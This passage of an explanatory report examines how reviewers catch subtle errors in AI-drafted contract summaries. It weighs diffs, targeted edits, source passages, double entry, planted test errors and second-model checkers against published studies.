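Still, the suspicion is reasonable. Under the assumptions for the better model, 45% of reviewed summaries contain an error, so anyone who sent out 50 of them in a year almost certainly sent at least one with an error. If those assumptions hold, the 38% who felt confident would have less reason for their view than those who suspected an error. But "probably, but no one noticed" is a guess, so it can't be used to count errors.

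The same survey found that 85% of respondents spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before they go to a client. Half an hour is enough for 39 comparisons at 45.8 seconds each, which would cover about a fifth of the details in the manager's summary.

In another survey, reported by Gaetano (2026) in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or people outside the company. Audit findings are firmer evidence than suspicion, but the published summary gives neither a sponsor nor a sample size. The 26% is also a share of executives, each of whom could be reporting one error or a hundred. Firms that audit more will find more errors, so a low figure could be a sign of weak auditing.

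A third survey, of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf, provides even less evidence about subtle errors. IBM, which sells AI systems and software for governing them, commissioned it in September 2026. Four in five executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*).

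The survey's incidents included malfunctioning agents, exposed data, security breaches and faulty decisions based on AI, according to a Korean account, 최 (2026), *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%*. The result therefore doesn't mean that four in five boards read a wrong figure in their papers. Someone had noticed each incident and reported it upwards, so the survey would not include an error that nobody noticed, such as a wrong price cap of 5.3% that everyone believed.

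## How review is organised, and which changes catch more errors

The purchasing manager follows a review routine familiar to many offices. The manager asks a model for a draft, reads it, checks the contract if something looks odd, has the model correct any errors found, and sends the result to a colleague for approval. A subtle error can slip through at any of these steps. Researchers have tested remedies for several of the steps, but seldom on contracts.

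### Targeted edits and diffs

Suppose the manager wants to edit the contract itself, changing the payment period in clause 9 from 30 days to 45. The model rewrites all 30 clauses and mistakenly changes the start date to 1 July. A person reading the new version would have to notice one believable date among 30 clauses. A *diff*, a computed display of every difference between two versions of a text, would show only the new payment period and the unrequested change to the start date.

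A diff works because software compares the words regardless of how plausible they are. It also leaves the manager only two changes to check, one of which is wrong, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. A diff shows a deleted "unless" as a crossed-out word, while the new text alone has no gap where the word used to be.

None of this helps the manager check that a summary keeps the contract's meaning. A summary turns a long clause into one line, so nearly every word differs, and a diff, which compares wording, would mark the correct details as heavily as the wrong 5.3%.

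A milder version of the problem arises when a model rewords a contract while editing it. If it harmlessly rephrases 150 sentences, the wrong date is one of 152 marked changes, and the manager is again looking for a rare error. A diff is therefore most useful when the model changes only what it was asked to change. Telling the model to leave the rest alone helps, but it is more reliable to have the model write only the replacement passage and let ordinary software insert it, so that the model never rewrites the rest of the contract.

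*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system of this kind for research papers. The model may replace one block of at most 40 lines. Software accepts the edit only if the paper still typesets without serious errors, every citation is known, and every reported number appears in the experiment log. Otherwise the old version stays.

In the main test, Yang scripted whole-section rewrites to change an unrelated "12 layers" to "16 layers", so all 192 rewrites made that change, while targeted edits never did. A second test is more informative because a real model proposed the edits. The software accepted 75% of them. Of those, 94% fixed the fault and 94% left the "12 layers" line intact, so even narrow edits sometimes changed text they shouldn't have. This test had no whole-section rewrites by a real model for comparison, and the system is part of a commercial writing product.

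Targeted edits can also land in the wrong place. In one common format, the model quotes the phrase it wants to replace and then gives the new wording. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested this format on 97 edits with known correct results. The format failed on 11, each time because the quoted phrase occurred more than once in the document. Contracts often repeat phrases, and "30 days" might appear in the clauses on payment, defects and termination. Quoting the whole sentence or giving line numbers usually avoids the problem.

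Models with editing tools vary in how often they edit by running a program. In the repeated-editing test by Laban and colleagues, GPT 4.1 made only 10% of its edits this way, compared with 45% for GPT 5.4, so stronger models may benefit more from the tools.

### The relevant passage beside the answer

When a diff can't help, the manager has to find the right clause and compare it with the summary. Software can find the clause, and Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested whether this makes people better at checking.

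The study recruited 162 members of the American public online and showed each of them 15 answers that an AI model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers covered where a study took place, what technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect using one of three aids, with 54 people in each group. One group had the full article as a searchable PDF, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third read an AI model's explanation of the answer.

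| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

(The 45.8 seconds is the checking time used in the earlier cost calculation.)

A perfect checker would have accepted 70% of the answers. People with the full article came close, people with the paragraphs accepted slightly too few, and people with AI explanations accepted far too many. The groups' differences in the share of correct judgments could have been due to chance, but they clearly differed in how well they detected wrong answers, and people with AI explanations did worst.

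The averages in the table are enough to estimate the detection rates. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong,

**detection rate = ½ × [1 + (share judged rightly − share accepted) ÷ 0.3]**

The false-alarm rates follow in the same way:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

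These estimates suggest that the explanations mainly changed people's response criterion, so that they needed much more evidence before calling an answer wrong. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones differed little. On the usual scale from signal detection theory, where 0 means guessing, it comes out at about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation. Overall accuracy doesn't show this change because it counts false alarms and misses equally, though a miss could be far worse for the manager.

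According to Irons and colleagues, this happened because the paragraphs supply evidence and leave the decision to the person, while an explanation also recommends a decision. People given explanations didn't trust them more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they did place more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

However, these explanations were not a fair sample of what an AI checker can do, because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer. Its explanations therefore often supported wrong answers, although some pointed out the mistake. But participants read that a different AI would "check the answer and explain why it thinks the answer is correct or not". Explanations that give the case for and against an answer might work better. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which such explanations reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate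 it.

Many of the planted errors were also much larger than a wrong price cap. One moved a study from Scotland to Alberta, and another replaced camera traps with drones carrying thermal cameras. Anyone who found the right paragraph would have seen the difference at once. But the participants weren't professionals and had little stake in the result, so a careful contract manager might catch more errors of the same size.

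The researchers discarded an article's results if a participant had hardly used the aid. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about *d*, the chance that a comparison shows the error, but almost none about *s*, the chance that a reviewer makes the comparison. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people who were given links to sources never opened one.

Short passages can leave out context that a reviewer needs. For simple answers, such as a location, the aid made no difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with AI explanations. They also scored higher than those with paragraphs, but that gap could have been chance. The price cap is a simple answer, and clause 12 alone would be enough to check it. But the right to terminate might depend on a definition of "material breach" in clause 1 and an exception near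 the end of the contract, and a tool that showed only the termination clause would leave both out.

### Comparing by eye and entering the data twice

Even with the right passage on the screen, people are surprisingly bad at comparing two sets of details by eye. The evidence comes from data entry, in which someone copies figures from paper forms into a computer. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to one of three methods. Some entered the data once, some entered it once and checked it against the forms by eye, and the rest used double entry, in which they entered everything twice and the computer highlighted any differences.

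Students who checked by eye ended up with about 31 times as many errors as those who used double entry (2,958% more), and did not do significantly better than students who hadn't checked at all. Because of their errors, 66% of those who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistent a questionnaire is.

In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) tested how well people find errors that somebody else made, as reviewers of AI drafts must do. They planted errors in 680 entries and asked 38 students to find and correct them. On average, 12.4 errors remained after students checked by eye, 1.1 after an experimenter read the forms aloud while the student watched the screen, and 0.5 after double entry. Only seven students used reading aloud, and only the difference between double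 entry and checking by eye was reliable.

*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger version with 412 students. Double entry was again by far the most accurate method, but it was slow. Reading aloud did less well than in the earlier study. Students who read aloud alone were often more accurate than those who worked with a partner, but they were more accurate than those who checked by eye on only one type of data.

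Double entry probably works so well because typing a figure forces a person to read it. A reviewer comparing "3.5%" with "5.3%" by eye may notice only two small percentages with the same digits. With double entry, the reviewer has to type each character of the contract's figure in order, and software then compares the entries.

An AI summary can serve as the first entry. The manager makes the second by opening the contract, with the summary closed, and filling in a short form with the price cap, start date, termination conditions and renewal terms. Comparing the form with the summary would expose omissions as well as wrong details, because the form has a line for renewal even if the summary never mentions it. Doing this for all 200 details would take far too long. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of four drug trials, found that double entry reduced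 errors but had little effect on the trials' conclusions, so the second entry should focus on details that could change a decision.

A second AI model could make the second entry if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. If two models each get 2% of details wrong and their errors are independent, both will get the same detail wrong 0.04% of the time, or about once in 12 summaries. If they share a quarter of their errors, this happens about once per summary. Two models trained on many contracts with 5% caps might even produce the same wrong figure.

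### Answering before seeing the draft

The form also requires the manager to write down an answer before seeing the machine's, which should reduce automation bias. The results from double entry are encouraging, but double entry combines a fresh reading of the source with a comparison by software, so these experiments don't show how much answering first contributes.

Commitment also seems fragile. When students using double entry in the larger experiment left errors, they had made the two entries match, sometimes by introducing a new mistake. Barchard and colleagues suggest asking a new person to resolve the mismatches. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes such an arrangement, in which two people enter the data independently and a third settles the differences. In a small office, the manager can do all three jobs, but should keep the original form and reopen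 the contract before changing either figure.

The source of the first answer matters. A colleague who joined last week can't give a price cap from memory, and a guess of "about 5%" would make an incorrect 5.3% look right.

### When several people sign off

A second reviewer who also has to sign off should catch errors that the first missed. In the earlier example, a manager who compares 60 of the 200 details has a 26% chance of finding and fixing a given subtle error. If two people worked that way independently, the chance that at least one of them would find and fix it would be 46%.

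But each reviewer may compare fewer details because the other is also checking. If both compare 30, the chance of catching the error falls to 29%, hardly better than one person working alone. If both compare 20, it falls to 23%, which is worse than having one reviewer.

That is a calculation, not an observation of real offices, but it is plausible. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors, and a colleague's signature could have the same effect. Ehrlich nearly missed an invented quotation because the case already felt checked. The two reviewers may also look at the same things, since both will probably check the price cap and neither may think to test the termination clause.

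Johnson and colleagues cite a Japanese proofreading study in which collaboration made people more likely to detect errors. When two people check a text against its source together, neither can easily assume that the other has done it. Adding another check doesn't always help, though. The title of one data-entry study begins *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* and describes the practice as an avoidable cost.

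A firm could instead have each reviewer read the whole summary but compare a different 60 details. This would raise the chance that one of them catches a given error to about half, with no extra checks. The reviewers would also have to write down which details they compared, so the second signature would no longer imply a check that nobody had made.

### Planted test errors

Another way to keep reviewers alert is to plant errors on purpose. The pictures used by Becker and colleagues suggest that this helps mainly with the kinds of error planted. Planting has a second use, which may be the better reason for doing it: it shows a firm how many errors its reviewers miss. If planted and real errors are equally hard to find,

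**real errors left ≈ real errors found × (planted errors missed ÷ planted errors found)**

Suppose the firm plants 20 errors across a month's summaries. Reviewers find 8 of them and miss 12, and they also find 6 real errors. The estimate is then 6 × 12 ÷ 8, or 9 real errors still in the text. This is rough, because finding 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%, but most firms know even less about their reviewers.

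The estimate depends on how the firm makes the planted errors. If they are obvious, such as moving a supplier from Scotland to Alberta, reviewers will find nearly all of them and the firm will conclude that few real errors remain. Irons and colleagues asked a model for "plausible but incorrect answers", then edited them by hand to match the format and level of detail of the correct ones. A firm could do the same and ask specifically for swapped digits, dropped conditions and neighbouring dates.

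It would also need a list of every planted error and a program to confirm that none remains before the document goes out, because a planted error that reached the supplier would be as harmful as a real one.

### Highlighting doubtful details

Highlighting can direct a reviewer to the details most likely to be wrong. The colour-coded ratings in the trial by Qazi and colleagues probably helped physicians in this way. But highlighting may also lead people to stop checking everything else, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid didn't flag.

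Whether highlighting helps therefore depends on what the reviewer would have done without it. In the worst case, the manager checks only the highlighted details. If those cover half of the errors, *s* becomes 0.5, which is better than if the manager would have compared only 30% of the details, but much worse than if they would have compared them all. A firm could avoid much of this loss by asking the manager to also compare some randomly chosen details that aren't highlighted.

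Software also needs a good way to decide what to highlight. It could use the model's own uncertainty to flag details where the right token was only slightly more likely than the alternatives. But this would miss details where the model gave a wrong token a high probability, as it might with a price cap that is common in other contracts but wrong in this one.

Fixed rules are cruder but don't depend on the model. The study of data managers compared questionnaires chosen at random with those selected by electronic filters. Random selection turned up 1 wrong age in 800 forms, while the age filter turned up 11 in 416. For the number of children, the counts were 9 errors in 800 forms and 12 in 223. A third filter, for age at marriage, raised many false alarms and brought no reliable gain.

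A simple rule for a contract summary would be to highlight every number, date and clause reference that doesn't appear anywhere in the contract. Yang's system applies much the same test to research papers. The rule would flag the figure 5.3% as long as no other clause contains it, but it would miss a number copied from the source into the wrong place, like the passenger count in the *RAGTruth* example.

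### A second model as the checker

Firms can also ask a second model to read the draft, but without the source it has much the same trouble as a person. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) tested this at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. They changed names, dates, numbers, units and other words in news articles, then asked GPT 5.4 to mark the wrong words without giving it anything to consult.

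When GPT 5.4 marked a word as wrong, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 39% of the wrong words. It did best when the surrounding text revealed the error. It was also fairly good at catching wrong units and orders of magnitude. These errors often produce absurd results, like a record body weight of 635 g instead of 635 kg, whereas a cap of 5.3% looks plausible even if it's wrong.

The researchers also ran the test on 147 errors that Nikkei had printed and later corrected. On a score that combines both rates, GPT 5.4 fell from 52% on the artificial errors to 17% on these. The real errors had all got past the newspaper's own checks, so they were probably harder to catch than average.

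Giving the checker the source doesn't guarantee a good result. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 compare edited documents with the originals and rate from 0 to 100 how closely their meanings matched. They report that general-purpose measures, including this AI judge, explained at most 25% of the variance in the researchers' own reconstruction scores.

That limit applies to the harder documents, those within 20% of the original's length. For these, the judge captured about 22% of the variation, and simple measures of shared wording captured about 16%. Across all the documents, many of which were obviously too short or too long, the judge's correlation was 0.634, which means it captured about 40%. The judge tended to rate damaged documents highly because they still looked like the originals, a mistake human readers also make.

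GPT-5 succeeded at finding altered quotations in the legal test by Liu and colleagues, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks were very different. Checking a quotation requires finding one passage and comparing the words, rather than forming an overall impression of a whole document.

"Is this summary accurate?" is therefore probably a poor question to ask a second model. A better request would be "For each statement, quote the sentence in the contract that supports it." The manager then gets passages instead of a verdict, and passages were more helpful in the CSIRO experiment. Software can check that each quoted sentence is in the contract. Models newer than GPT 5.4 will probably find more errors, but the manager would still need a passage to check whether a particular finding was right.

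The second model shouldn't be free to rewrite the draft. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), on answers to financial questions, warns that even a well-aimed check can damage correct text if it sets off a full rewrite. The paper's method links each suspected error to a place in the source and restricts how the model may fix it. For example, the model may only add text if something is missing, and may only replace the figures involved if two are in the wrong columns. If no edit looks likely to help on balance, the draft stays as it is.

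The reasoning behind the last rule is roughly

**expected gain = chance the detail is wrong × chance the repair fixes it − chance it is right × chance the repair spoils it**

When errors are rare, a checker that spoils even a small share of the correct details can introduce as many errors as it fixes. Of the 200 details in the manager's summary, 4 are wrong. A checker that repairs 80% of the wrong details and spoils 1% of the right ones would leave about 2.8 errors. If it spoiled 2%, it would leave about 4.7, more than the original 4.

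### The contract summary, reviewed again

For the manager's summary, a sensible combination starts with the cheapest check. Software looks for numbers, dates and clause references that aren't in the contract. The manager then fills in a form with about 15 key terms from the contract before opening the summary. A second model quotes the passage behind each statement, and the manager reads the passages for the terms with the most money at stake. The table shows which errors each step should catch:

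| Step | Price cap | Start date | Termination clause | Clause 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software looks for items that aren't in the contract | Yes, unless 5.3% appears elsewhere | Yes, unless 1 July appears elsewhere | No, because "30 days" is in the contract | Yes |
| Manager fills in key terms first | Yes | Yes | Only if the form asks what must happen during the 30 days | No |
| Second model quotes the supporting passage | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the manager reads the whole clause | Yes, because there is nothing to quote |

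The termination clause is still the hardest, so the form should have managers write down, from the contract, what has to happen during the 30-day period as well as how long it lasts. They can then compare their answer with the summary.

Comparing 60 details at random gave the manager about a 2% chance of finding and fixing all three altered details. With the form, the manager compares all three. Suppose the comparison works 98% of the time for the cap and the date, because software makes it, but still 80% of the time for the termination clause. The chance of fixing all three then rises to about 67%. These inputs, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, and the result depends on the three details being among the 15 on the form. Most of the improvement comes from choosing which details to compare. The manager would also make only a quarter as many comparisons, which would take half an hour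 at two minutes each.

If the manager asks the model to fix the four errors and it rewrites the whole summary, it could also change any of the other 196 details. A diff between the two versions would show those changes, since most of the wording should match, but for four errors it is easier to type the corrections by hand.
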